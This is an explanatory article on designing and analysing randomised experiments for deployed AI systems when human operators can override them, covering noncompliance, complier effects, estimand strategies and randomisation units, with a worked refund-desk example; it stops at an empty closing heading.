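# Running experiments in deployed AI systems when operators can override them

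## What is an experiment on a deployed AI system, and what is an override?

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation uses on real cases, for example to answer customers, draft case notes or advise a doctor during an appointment. An experiment on such a system randomly assigns cases, workers or sites to get the AI or continue without it, then compares the two groups' outcomes. An override is a decision by the system's operators to set the AI aside, in a single case or across the whole deployment. Overrides complicate these experiments because they let operators change who gets the AI, which the experiment relies on chance to decide.

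Suppose an online shop's staff have until now answered every refund request themselves. The shop buys an AI system that can read a request, look up the order, talk to the customer, and pay or refuse the refund. Staff can follow the AI's cases on a screen and take over any of them. The shop, including the staff who act for it, is the operator, which means the party that runs the system in use. The company that built the AI is the developer, and it may never see any of the requests.

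The desk is invented but closely resembles a real one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where an AI built on a large language model handled standardised customer chats by itself. Each chat had a human supervisor who could step in and finish it.

### Releasing a system in stages

A careful shop could give the AI 5% of requests at first rather than all of them, check the results, raise the share to 20%, check again, and continue until the AI handles all requests or none. This is staged deployment, which software firms call phased release or staged rollout. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes it as a sequence of A/B tests (the industry's name for randomised experiments) in which the share of users on the new version grows until the firm launches it fully or drops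 it. Apple's App Store offers app makers a fixed seven-day schedule, while Google's equivalent leaves the schedule more open. Starting small limits how many people a fault reaches, but it also delays the benefits of a good new version for everyone else. Li and colleagues note that this loss adds up quickly for a company that releases thousands of features a year.

Public bodies have also adopted the practice. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) says in its technical standard for the government's use of AI that agencies "must" phase roll-outs. Its *Statement 35* suggests splitting traffic between the old and new versions, or starting with a subset of users, to find problems before full deployment.

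A staged deployment can find problems with an AI system without measuring the system's effects. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) sets out four phases for a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings between officers and their clients. The tool is deployed by Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation services. In the first phase, one or two officers use it for at most 20 meetings a week, and Recidiviz staff check every output within two business days. The cap then rises to 50 meetings, then to 200, and is removed in the last phase. Before each move up, error rates must fall below a stricter threshold than the last, and a sustained spike in errors sends the tool back a phase. Recidiviz should learn a good deal from this about how often the summaries are wrong. But Inagaki describes no comparison group of officers working without the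 tool, so the procedure cannot show whether clients fare better when their officer has it.

### Why watching shows less than comparing

Suppose repeat complaints at the refund desk fall by a fifth in the AI's first month. The AI may be the reason, but so may the end of post-Christmas returns, a change of courier, or the fact that the best staff volunteered to work with the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* lists similar explanations: selection, other changes in the organisation at the same time, and adopters who are more motivated than their colleagues. Any of these can make results improve alongside AI use even if the AI has no effect.

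A staged rollout does not solve this, because the people who get a release first may differ from those who get it later. Weber (2017), on the blog of the streaming service Twitch, described this problem with app updates on Google's store. Users could take several days to install a new release, so the groups in a staged rollout were biased samples. Twitch had to measure how much the groups already differed before the release and correct for it, but such corrections account only for measured differences.

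Random assignment balances the other factors, on average. If a coin toss decides whether each refund request goes to the AI or to a member of staff, both groups will tend to have a similar mix of seasons, couriers and customer tempers. Any difference in results then comes from the effect of the AI plus chance, and the part due to chance shrinks as the number of requests grows.

Alibaba did roughly this in a staged deployment with one experimental stage. It randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of them supervised the AI on its share of chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The day after the trial ended, Alibaba began giving the AI to all workers.

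*Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI and judges, reports that observational studies in this field typically compare outcomes before and after a court adopts a risk score, and it identifies only one randomised field trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home before trial, and described it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Clerks gave the judge a printout with risk scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

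A cheaper option is shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live cases and its output is recorded but not acted on. At the refund desk, this would show how often the AI and the staff disagree, but not how customers react to a refusal from a machine or what staff do once they see the AI's answer. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, likewise point out that accuracy scores on stored data describe only the algorithm, not what happens when a person starts to use it.

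Shadow mode is more useful inside an experiment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care (2025)* reports that Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic an AI tool that comments on their decisions, and ran the same tool silently for the other half. Penda could then compare the patients for whom the tool raised a warning with those for whom it would have raised one.

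### Assignment, treatment and outcome

Three variables describe each refund request. Z is the assignment, with Z = 1 if the draw gives the request to the AI and Z = 0 if it gives it to staff. D is the treatment received, with D = 1 if the AI's handling was final and D = 0 if a person's was. Y is the outcome the shop cares about, such as whether the customer writes again about the same problem within seven days, which is one of the measures Alibaba uses.

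Suppose a stage covers 1,000 requests and the draw gives 500 to the AI. Staff override the AI in 100 of those, so Z = 1 for 500 requests but D = 1 for only 400. An override changes D and may change Y through D. It doesn't change Z, because the draw has already happened.

Without overrides, the assignment Z and the treatment received D would be equal for every unit, and many designs assume that they are. Li and colleagues state this assumption in a parenthesis and call it "full compliance". Economists and statisticians have long worked with trials in which Z and D differ. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, gave the standard analysis of trials where assignment is as good as random but compliance is imperfect. A unit can also receive AI help it was not assigned. For example, a staff member whose request was assigned Z = 0 may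 paste it into a chatbot on her phone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* counts such unsanctioned use among the threats to a trial.

In studies where the AI only advises, the letter D often has a different meaning and stands for the human's decision. Imai and colleagues, like Wang and Baiocchi, use Z for whether the judge or doctor sees the advice and D for what he or she then decides. In that sense, a judge who reads the advice and ignores it has still received the treatment. At the refund desk, the AI acts for itself, so the treatment does not take place if the AI is ignored.

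D also isn't always a clear zero or one. If the AI writes the first six messages of a chat and an employee writes the last four, the customer has been served by both. Someone has to decide how to record that chat, preferably before looking at the outcomes.

### The forms of an override

Overrides come at two levels. A case override replaces, reverses or interrupts what the AI does in one case. A rollout override pauses, shrinks, reverses or cancels a stage of the deployment. The common forms look like this at the refund desk:

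| Form | Level | What happens at the desk | What it does to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting advice | Case | The AI proposes a refusal; an employee pays instead | Z stays 1, D is 0 |
| Reversing an action | Case | The AI has refused; an employee apologises and pays | Z stays 1, but the customer has met the AI's decision first |
| Interrupting a running system | Case | An employee takes over a chat halfway | Z stays 1, D is part AI and part human |
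| Pausing a stage | Rollout | The shop sends all new requests to staff while it looks into a fault | The draw stops, so later requests have no Z |
| Rolling back | Rollout | The shop returns to an older version or to staff alone | D is 0 for the new AI from then on, whatever the draw had planned |

A case override shows up in one row of the data, where an analyst can find and count it if the shop keeps good logs, while a rollout override leaves rows missing. Different people usually make the two decisions. An employee can take over a chat on a hunch, but pausing a stage is done by a manager or under a rule.

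Case overrides can be very common. Wang and colleagues looked at 11,069 chats that Alibaba's AI handled under supervision. Workers took over 12.3% of them on their own initiative and another 52.7% after a monitoring algorithm raised an alert, mostly because the customer's problem was beyond the AI and sometimes because the customer was getting annoyed. The AI finished only 35.0% by itself. Both kinds of takeover are case overrides, but an experimenter can know far more in advance about when the second kind will occur, because it starts with a programmed alert, while the first depends on a worker's judgement.

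Alarms can also lead to overrides of rollouts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36* recommends that agencies set up an automatic return to the last stable version for pre-defined critical failures, and that a person analyse any other failure and decide what to do. A trigger is a measurable condition set in advance, such as one of these pre-defined failures.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. An intervention is temporary and covers one case or a stretch of time, while the system stays active in the background and then resumes. An emergency stop shuts the system down. His example is the brake assistant in lorries, which can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway in front. Some drivers switch it off at such moments and then forget to switch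 it on again. At the refund desk, an employee might disable the AI for one difficult customer and leave it off all afternoon. An override meant for one case would then take dozens of requests from the AI, each with Z = 1 and D = 0.

Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, a lasting change to the system itself. If staff overrule every refusal involving shoes, it makes sense to change how the AI treats shoes, but from then on the experiment is testing a different AI.

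People sometimes override an AI to learn something. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores an AI's warning that the current pump is about to fail, to see whether the warning is right. This is a kind of experiment, though it tests only one pump.

### Why operators keep the right, and why an experimenter might regret it

Part of the reason for allowing overrides is that a system can cause harm nobody foresaw. Recidiviz worries about a case note recording that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite, since such an error can lead to someone losing their liberty. Inagaki holds that overall improvement does not justify a worse outcome for any individual. On that view, operators need a way to intervene in individual cases even when the system improves outcomes on average.

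Staff may also have information that the system lacks. The scores in Dane County are based on nine factors, including age and criminal history. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and years in the area. An employee at the refund desk may know that a warehouse flooded last week. The strength of this argument depends on how well people use what they know, and Imai and colleagues observe that humans still make consequential decisions even where research has warned of human frailties.

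Responsibility is a separate matter that depends less on whether the staff judge better than the AI. Somebody has to answer for the decision, and it is hard to hold a person accountable for something she could not change. Alibaba assigned every AI chat to a named worker who remained responsible for completing it. *AI and Human Oversight (2025)* similarly ties oversight to accountability and human rights, and in some fields oversight is a legal requirement.

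For an experimenter, the same 100 overruled requests are a problem because staff did not pick them at random. They probably took the angry customers and the unusual cases, so the 400 requests left with the AI are no longer comparable to the 500 that went to staff. A manager who halts the stage after one bad week may also leave too few requests to tell a bad system from bad luck. But banning overrides during the trial would test a refund desk that the shop does not plan to run.

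An override protects the people whose cases are open now, and it also changes what the operator can learn to help people in later cases.

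## What does an override do to the evidence?

Statisticians call it noncompliance when a unit in an experiment does not get its randomly assigned treatment, as when a patient in a drug trial never takes the pills. A case override is also noncompliance, but an operator chooses which cases lose the treatment. Operators tend to choose the difficult cases, which causes most of the problems with the evidence.

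Consider a larger stage at the refund desk, with 10,000 requests, half of which the draw gives to the AI. A request ends in harm if the shop wrongly refuses the refund. Eight requests in ten are easy, and staff cause harm in 5% of them. The other two in ten are hard, and staff cause harm in 30% of those. The AI does slightly better than staff on easy requests, with harm in 4%. Staff recognise every hard request in the AI's group, override the AI and handle the request as they always have. These are invented numbers, and real staff would not sort requests so neatly, but they let us check each method of analysis against a known truth. The shop's log would look like this:

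| Requests | Number | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI, left to the AI | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Assigned to the AI, overridden | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Assigned to staff | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

The log does not show which requests in the staff group were hard, because nobody there had an AI to override.

### Four effects from one log

The intention-to-treat effect compares the two groups as randomly assigned, regardless of what happened afterwards. Harm occurred in 460 of the 5,000 requests assigned to the AI (9.2%), compared with 10% of those assigned to staff. The effect of introducing the AI at a desk where staff override it in this way is therefore a reduction in harm of 0.8 percentage points.

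A per-protocol analysis keeps only the cases that were handled as assigned. The analyst drops the 1,000 overridden requests and finds harm in 4% of the remaining 4,000. The staff group had harm in 10% of its requests, so the analyst reports an effect of −6 percentage points.

An as-treated analysis keeps all cases but groups them by who actually handled them. The overridden requests count as staff requests, which raises the staff harm rate to 800 in 6,000, or 13.3%. The reported effect grows to −9.3 points.

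The AI actually prevents one harm per hundred easy requests and has no effect on the hard ones. The per-protocol analysis is wrong because it removes the hard requests from the AI's group but leaves them in the staff's group. The as-treated analysis is worse because it assigns all 2,000 hard requests to the staff's group and none to the AI's.

This error can make a harmful system look safer than staff. Suppose the AI caused harm in 8% of easy requests, three points more than staff. The intention-to-treat analysis would show a 2.4-point increase in harm. The per-protocol analysis would show a 2-point decrease, because 8% is below staff's harm rate of 10% across easy and hard requests together.

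The biased figures also look more certain than the sound one, so a manager comparing them might well trust a biased one. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from about −2.0 to +0.4 points, so the shop could not rule out that the AI made no difference. The per-protocol interval runs from about −7 to −5 points, which excludes zero.

The fourth effect is the complier effect, which is the average effect among compliers, the units that get the treatment if the draw assigns it and do not get it otherwise. At the refund desk, the compliers are the requests that staff would leave to the AI. Requests in the staff group can be compliers too, because the definition depends on what would happen under either result of the draw. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this effect the local average treatment effect, and much of the literature uses that name.

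### Deriving the complier effect

We can use the overridden requests to estimate the complier effect. The AI's group had 1,000 of them, with 300 harms. Because requests were assigned at random, the staff group should contain about 1,000 requests of the same kind, also with about 300 harms. Subtracting these from the staff group's totals leaves 200 harms in 4,000 requests, or 5%. The AI's harm rate on the 4,000 requests it handled was 4%, so the estimated complier effect is −1.0 percentage point, which matches the true effect.

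The same steps work in general. Let Y(1) be the outcome of a request if the AI handles it and Y(0) the outcome if staff do. Let p be the share of requests that staff would leave to the AI, and write E for an average. The average outcomes in the two groups are:

AI group: p × E[Y(1) among compliers] + (1 − p) × E[Y(0) among the overridden]

Staff group: p × E[Y(0) among compliers] + (1 − p) × E[Y(0) among those staff would have overridden]

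The last terms are equal on average and cancel when we subtract one line from the other. This leaves:

intention-to-treat effect = p × complier effect

Dividing by p gives the complier effect, here −0.8 / 0.8 = −1.0. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* calls units like the overridden requests "never-takers" because they go untreated regardless of the draw. It attributes the whole difference between the groups to the compliers for the same reason.

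Overrides reduce precision, and dividing by p does not restore it. When overrides shrink an effect to p times its original size, detecting it takes roughly 1/p² times as many cases. With 80% of requests left to the AI, the shop needs about 1.6 times as many. Alibaba's AI finished only 35% of its chats by itself, and if only those chats count as treated, detecting the effect takes about eight times as many.

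*Adaptive Instrument Design for Indirect Experiments* (2023) argues that where people may decline an AI's suggestion, it is highly informative to separate the suggestion's effect on their choices from the effect of the treatment they choose. An intention-to-treat effect combines the two. The method for separating them requires random assignment. *Mind the Gap* (2023) offers it for recommendations that are "truly randomized" and treats the output of a predictive model as a different setting. Without random assignment, a shop that compared the requests its AI recommended refusing with those it recommended paying would be comparing different kinds of request.

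### When the overridden cases change too

The derivation assumes that an overridden request turns out the same as it would have if the draw had initially sent it to staff. This is the exclusion assumption, which Angrist and colleagues made central to the standard analysis. Formally, the assignment Z can affect the outcome Y only through the treatment received, D.

This could fail in several ways at the refund desk. An employee who reads the AI's draft before rejecting it may notice a detail in the order history that she would have missed. The AI's reasoning may also persuade her to refuse a refund she would otherwise have given. If the AI has already sent its refusal, the customer is angry before the employee replies. In all three cases, the AI has influenced the outcome even though D is 0.

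Suppose reading the AI's draft helps staff, so they cause harm in 27% of the requests they override rather than 30%. The AI group's harm rate falls to 8.6%, the intention-to-treat effect becomes −1.4 percentage points, and dividing by 0.8 gives −1.75, although the true effect on the requests the AI handled is still −1.0. If the draft instead misleads staff and their harm rate on overridden requests rises to 34%, both groups have a 10% harm rate. The calculation then gives a complier effect of zero, even though the AI causes less harm than staff on every kind of request it handles.

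The error equals the change in the overridden cases multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of cases that staff don't override. That multiplier is 0.25 when staff override a fifth of the cases. It is almost 1.9 when they override 65%, as in Alibaba's trial, so a small change in how staff handle those cases can produce an error much larger than the effect the analyst wants to measure.

Jones (2015) argues in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* that, in some common settings, the exclusion restriction is likely to fail among exactly the units whose treatment the assignment does not change. Overrides seem to create such a setting. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018) point out in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables* that exclusion holds in a drug trial if neither patients nor doctors know who got the real pill and there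 is no placebo effect. An operator can't be blinded in this way because she has to see what the AI is doing before she can overrule it.

The people affected by a decision can sometimes be blinded. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) studies AI advice, so its D is the human's decision, and it calls the exclusion assumption "single-blinded treatment assignment". The assumption is that if the human would decide the same way with and without the advice, the outcome would also be the same. That is easier to believe when the people affected never learn whether an AI was involved.

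A deployment in Sierra Leone comes closer to meeting the exclusion assumption than the refund desk does. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes how much of each medicine every public clinic should receive. The government started with five randomly selected districts out of 16. Planners could override the proposals but usually stayed close to them, with an overlap between proposed and actual allocations of 0.89 to 1 across the five districts. Chung and colleagues argue that exclusion is highly plausible because patients and clinic staff did not know about the deployment, and because assignment moved no stock unless a district adopted the proposal. This is convincing for the patients but a little less so for the district pharmacists, who saw the proposed quantities before changing them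 and may have used them as a guide.

The published results also show that a complier effect is easy to misread. Chung and colleagues report that consumption of the allocated products rose by 19% in the treated districts and by 37% among compliers. Overrides would account for only a small part of that gap, since dividing 19% by the compliance rate of about 0.89 gives about 21%. The two estimates are almost identical in standard deviations of consumption, at 0.116 and 0.115. Most of the gap seems to come from converting them into percentages, which for the complier figure involves a simple average of the percentage gains of the individual products.

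An experimenter who doubts the exclusion assumption can define the treatment more broadly. If D = 1 means that staff were shown the AI's output, every request assigned to the AI is treated, so there is no noncompliance and the complier effect equals the intention-to-treat effect. This definition no longer isolates the requests that the AI handled by itself, but it may be more honest where staff read everything the AI writes.

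### Defiers, and cases that affect each other

The derivation above also assumes that no request in the staff group gets the AI. If some do, because employees paste them into a chatbot, the analyst divides by the difference between the shares of the two groups that get the AI. If 80% of the AI group and 10% of the staff group get it, the divisor is 0.7. The two shares must differ, and EGAP adds that there must be no "defiers", units that get the treatment only if assigned to go without it.

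The refund desk could produce defiers. An employee who distrusts the AI with hard requests might always override it on them, but when the draw assigns her a hard request to handle alone, she feels stuck, asks the same AI what to do and follows its answer. If all staff behave like this, and the AI would cut harm in hard requests from 30% to 25%, the harm rate is still 9.2% in the AI group but falls to 9.0% in the staff group, because staff now use the AI for their hard requests. The analyst divides the difference of +0.2 by 0.6 and concludes that the AI raises harm by a third of a percentage point, when it lowers harm in both easy and hard requests. de Chaisemartin (2017) explains that with defiers present, the standard estimate is a weighted difference between the effects in compliers and in defiers, which can be very misleading. Blocking access to the AI for requests in the staff group would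 remove the problem.

There must also be no interference between cases. *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models* builds this assumption into its notation, in which each unit's outcome depends only on its own assignment and treatment. Overrides can break the assumption when the same people supervise the AI and handle the staff group's requests. If the AI handles 4,000 requests, staff have more time for the rest, so the staff group's results improve and the AI looks less useful than it is. If supervising the AI tires them, the bias goes the other way. Alibaba randomised workers rather than chats, which should limit the problem.

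### What would happen without overrides?

The shop can't tell from any of the four effects what would happen if it removed the override and let the AI handle everything. The AI finished none of the hard requests in the log, so its harm rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. Easy requests make up 80% of the total, and the AI would handle them with a 4% harm rate, so they would contribute 3.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The hard requests are the other 20% and would add between 0 and 20 points, so the overall harm rate without the override could be anywhere from 3.2% to 23.2%.

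Standard practice gives 10%, so the effect of an AI without overrides lies between −6.8 and +13.2 points. The range is 20 points wide, the same as the share of requests that staff overrode. Swanson and colleagues give the general rule that the range is never wider than the sum of the two groups' noncompliance rates. The random draw narrows the range a great deal. An analyst who knew only who handled each of the 10,000 requests and how it ended, and who assumed nothing more, could place the effect anywhere from −46.4 to +53.6 points.

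Collecting more requests would not narrow the range, because every new hard request would also go to staff. Assumptions can narrow it a little. It seems safe to assume that the AI does no better on hard requests than on easy ones, which raises the lower end from 3.2% to 4%. The upper end, which matters for safety, does not change.

Removing the override would reduce harm if the AI causes harm in fewer than 30% of hard requests, which is the staff's rate, and increase it if the AI's rate is higher. At a rate between 30% and 34%, the AI alone would still do better than staff working without AI, but worse than the AI and staff together. The shop can't tell from the log where the AI's rate falls, so it would need an experiment that lets the AI act on some of the requests staff want to take over.

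The complier effect covers only the cases where staff trust the AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI is better than staff overall. An AI that does one point better than staff in those cases may do much worse than them in the others, and the staff's distrust is some evidence that it does.

### Five ways to define the question

Drug trials have the same difficulty when patients stop a treatment or take something else as well. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, addressed it in E9(R1), its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). Under the addendum, researchers should define their estimand, the exact effect the trial is meant to estimate, before designing the trial. This includes deciding how to treat "intercurrent events", which occur after treatment starts and affect what the measurements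 mean or whether they exist, a definition that fits overrides well.

Kahan, Hindley and colleagues report in *The estimands framework* (2024) that drug regulators in Europe, the United States, China and several other places now require applicants to state their estimands. They show how much the choice of estimand can matter with an imaginary patient who stops treatment before the final measurement in the second month. The patient's score depends on the strategy: 0, because stopping counts as failure; 3, the last score while on treatment; or 9, the score that continued treatment would have produced, which a researcher would have to estimate.

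ICH describes five strategies. Applied to the 10,000 requests, where the staff group's harm rate is 10%, they give these answers:

| Strategy | How it treats an overridden request | Harm with the AI | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the actual outcome | 9.2% | How does the AI do with its operators? |
| Hypothetical | Uses the outcome if nobody had stepped in | 3.2% to 23.2% | How would the AI do alone? |
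| Composite | Counts the override as a failure | 23.2% | How often does the AI alone fail to finish a case safely? |
| While on treatment | Counts only what happened before the override | 3.2%, if no harm occurs before staff step in | How does the AI do for as long as operators let it act? |
| Principal stratum | Compares only requests that staff would leave to the AI, in both groups | 4%, against 5% for staff | How does the AI do where operators let it act? |

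#### The AI with its operators

The treatment policy strategy estimates the intention-to-treat effect and is the natural choice for a shop that plans to keep the override. It requires few assumptions, as long as the shop keeps tracking requests after staff take them over. If the records stop at the handover, the analyst has to guess 1,000 outcomes. Assuming that those requests turned out like the ones the AI kept would give the AI group a harm rate of 4% and bring back the per-protocol error of −6 points. ICH considers such an assumption often implausible.

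The result depends on the particular operators as well as on the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) uses intention-to-treat comparisons to choose between rules for giving advice, and must assume that people respond the same way whichever rule is in force. The shop must similarly assume that its staff will keep responding as they did during the experiment. If staff grow bored and catch only half of the hard requests, harm in the AI group could be anywhere from 6.2% to 16.2%.

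Overrides can also make a bad system look acceptable if the shop only wants to show that the AI is no worse than staff, perhaps because the AI is cheaper. ICH warns that in trials of this type, patients who switch treatments can make the two groups look alike even when the treatments differ. If staff override 90% of requests and the AI causes three extra harms per hundred of the remaining requests, the groups would differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and the AI might pass.

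#### The AI alone

The hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the override, and ICH insists that researchers specify which hypothetical they mean. "Without overrides" could mean the present AI with the override button removed, or a different AI good enough that nobody wants to press the button. The range from 3.2% to 23.2% applies to the first case.

ICH sees limited interest in asking how patients would have fared if they had stayed on a drug that was making them ill. The corresponding question for AI, how the system would have done without overrides, deserves more attention because supervisors cost money and a firm may want to do without them. But it is very hard to answer from the log. One common technique, inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives extra weight to cases that stayed on the treatment and resemble those that left. *Is inverse probability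 of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* compares it with per-protocol analysis in clinical trials. The technique can't be used for the hard requests at the refund desk, because none of them stayed with the AI to be weighted.

The composite strategy avoids guessing by making the override part of the outcome. If every override counts as a failure, the AI group has 160 harms and 1,000 overrides, which is 1,160 failures or 23.2%. This matches the top of the hypothetical range, which assumes that the AI would have caused harm each time it was overridden. The figure is useful for tracking how much of the work the AI can do unaided, but the comparison with staff is lopsided because nobody could override the staff group. ICH also asks that such a score reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. An employee's two-minute takeover is not as bad as a wrongful refusal, so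 a shop could give overrides a smaller weight based on what they cost.

#### The AI where operators let it act

The while-on-treatment strategy counts only outcomes up to the moment of the override. It suits harms that occur at a clear time, such as a false statement in the fourth message of a chat. On the invented numbers it gives 3.2%, the bottom of the hypothetical range, because it treats overridden requests as harmless. An anxious supervisor can therefore make an AI look safe by stepping in early. ICH recommends reporting how long treatment lasted alongside the result, and asks for particular care when the interrupting event is more common in one group, as overrides always are.

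The principal stratum strategy leads to the complier effect. ICH distinguishes this strategy sharply from dropping the cases in which the event occurred. It also says that per-protocol analysis does not estimate the effect in any principal stratum, because the analysis may compare different kinds of patients.

Sometimes the stratum is easy to find. Kahan and colleagues discuss a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some operations are cancelled after patients are randomly assigned. Cancellation can happen in either group and presumably has nothing to do with the fluids, so it is reasonable to leave out the cancelled patients from both groups. Overrides happen only in the AI's group, so the shop has to infer the matching requests in the other group, which requires the exclusion assumption. The shop should also report the size of the stratum, because a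 one-point improvement means less if staff leave only a third of requests to the AI.

#### Mixing strategies

A trial can use different strategies for different events. Suppose the shop plans to keep an automatic alert that hands angry customers to staff, but has also put extra supervisors on the desk for the trial. The shop could treat takeovers after an alert as part of the system, and ask what would have happened if the extra supervisors had not intervened. This works only if the log records why each takeover happened. ICH asks for that kind of detail whenever the choice of strategy depends on it, and says trial reports should give the number and timing of such events in each group.

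If a manager pauses a rollout stage and staff take over the open chats, each of those chats has had an intercurrent event and the five strategies apply. If the shop also stops checking how earlier requests turned out, the lost outcomes are missing data, which ICH distinguishes from intercurrent events. None of the five strategies solves that problem, so the shop should keep recording outcomes for every request it has already assigned.

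## What can be randomised when operators keep the last word?

In the simplest experiment at the refund desk, the shop randomly decides for each request whether the AI is used. It could instead randomise by employee, office or afternoon. It could also let everyone use the AI and randomise who gets a reminder to use it, or which overrides take effect. Staff can overrule the AI in all of these designs, but overrides weaken the evidence more in some than in others.

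### Cases

If the shop randomises each request separately, it estimates the effect of giving the AI one more request at a desk where people and AI already share the work. Case overrides cause the noncompliance described above, but the intention-to-treat estimate remains valid. Every employee works in both groups, so differences between employees largely cancel out and even a small desk gives a usable comparison.

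The drawback of randomising by request is spillover, or interference between requests. If the AI only gives advice, and a random half of the requests come with it, an employee who sees both kinds will carry habits from one to the other. She may learn from the advice which excuses are usually false and apply this to requests that come without it. Or she may ignore the advice because she finds it a nuisance when it appears only half the time.

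Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge whose response to an algorithm depends on how often she has received its advice. When she disagrees with the algorithm, she follows it with probability b + a × s, where s is the share of her past cases that came with advice. This probability is b + a/2 in a trial that gives advice on half of her cases and b + a after full deployment, so the trial understates the effect on her decisions. A trial can also overstate the effect if people can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, because they respond better in the trial than they will when every case comes with one.

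Imai and colleagues tested for spillover in the Dane County trial and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this kind of spillover, because it reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the share of cases with advice the same. In their model, the judge's habit depends on that share. They used the Dane County data to simulate several judges with such habits. Changing how the cases with advice were divided among the judges changed the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women, and barely at all for white men. Raji and Liu built the habits into the simulation, so it shows how large the error could get but doesn't measure the actual error in the Dane County trial.

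Wang and Baiocchi derive a formula for the error in outcomes, which is easy to apply to the refund desk. Suppose the AI's advice is right on 80% of requests. Employees who see it for the first time agree with it 10 percentage points more often than they would unaided, and those who see it on every request come to agree 30 points more often. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because the advice is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, so full deployment would raise accuracy by 18 points. If only half of the requests come with advice, the habit of agreeing grows half as strong, agreement rises by 20 points, and the gain measured in the trial is 12 points instead of 18.

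Randomising cases makes most sense for short trials, desks with few staff, and systems whose output staff in the comparison group never see.

### Operators and sites

The shop can avoid mixed habits by randomising employees, so that each one works with the AI for the whole trial or not at all. This estimates the effect of giving people the AI permanently, at least over the length of the trial. It is also the most common choice. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that 69% randomised decision-makers, 19% decisions and 4% groups of decision-makers. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use.

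Randomising employees gives fewer units than randomising requests, and requests handled by the same person tend to have similar outcomes. If differences between employees account for just 1% of the variation in outcomes, 10,000 requests divided among 20 employees contain about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. With so few people, chance could also put the three most sceptical employees in the AI group, and the result would reflect their overrides as much as the AI. If an employee in that group switches the AI off for a month, hundreds of requests will be handled without it, but the analyst should still count them all in the AI group.

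Colleagues also influence each other. They share opinions about the AI, and in a hospital they may compete for the same intensive care beds. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases, so that people in different groups rarely meet. That leaves even fewer units to randomise, and a manager who refuses the AI can keep an entire site from receiving the treatment.

### Alternating blocks of time

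Some spillover occurs through a shared queue or market rather than through habits, as when the AI's work frees staff time for the comparison group. Ride-hailing firms face a similar problem when they test a new fare algorithm on some drivers, because those drivers' behaviour changes what the others earn. The firms therefore randomly switch the whole city between the old and new versions. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out how often to switch.

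How often to switch versions depends on the carryover, the time for which one version still affects outcomes after a switch. Say the desk needs two hours to clear requests left over from the previous block. The analysis can use an hour only if one version has been running long enough for the other's effects to disappear. Frequent switching leaves few usable hours, but longer blocks reduce the number of independent draws. Under Bojinov and colleagues' assumptions, the best plan is to toss a fair coin every two hours to choose the version, with four-hour blocks at the start and end. In a 12-hour trial, the tosses come at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9.

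This estimates the difference between running the AI continuously and never running it. The estimate is noisy because its precision depends on the number of draws rather than the number of requests. Two weeks around the clock would give the desk 166 draws, even if it handled 50,000 requests. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) calls statistical power a central challenge and compares ways of removing predictable variation, such as adjusting for the outcome's average before the experiment. A shop with desks in several countries could also toss a separate coin for each desk, an extension that *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops.

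Bojinov and colleagues assume full compliance. A manager who gives the desk back to staff halfway through a bad AI block breaks that assumption, and the leftover requests may also affect the next block. If managers do this mainly on busy afternoons, an analyst who discards the interrupted blocks will compare the AI's quiet hours with the staff's ordinary hours. The analyst should instead keep those blocks and label them as they were randomly assigned.

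Switchbacks are a good choice when the effects of one case on another fade quickly and reach everyone at once. They do not solve the problem of habits, because staff work under both versions and what they learn from the AI lasts longer than two hours.

### Staggered start dates

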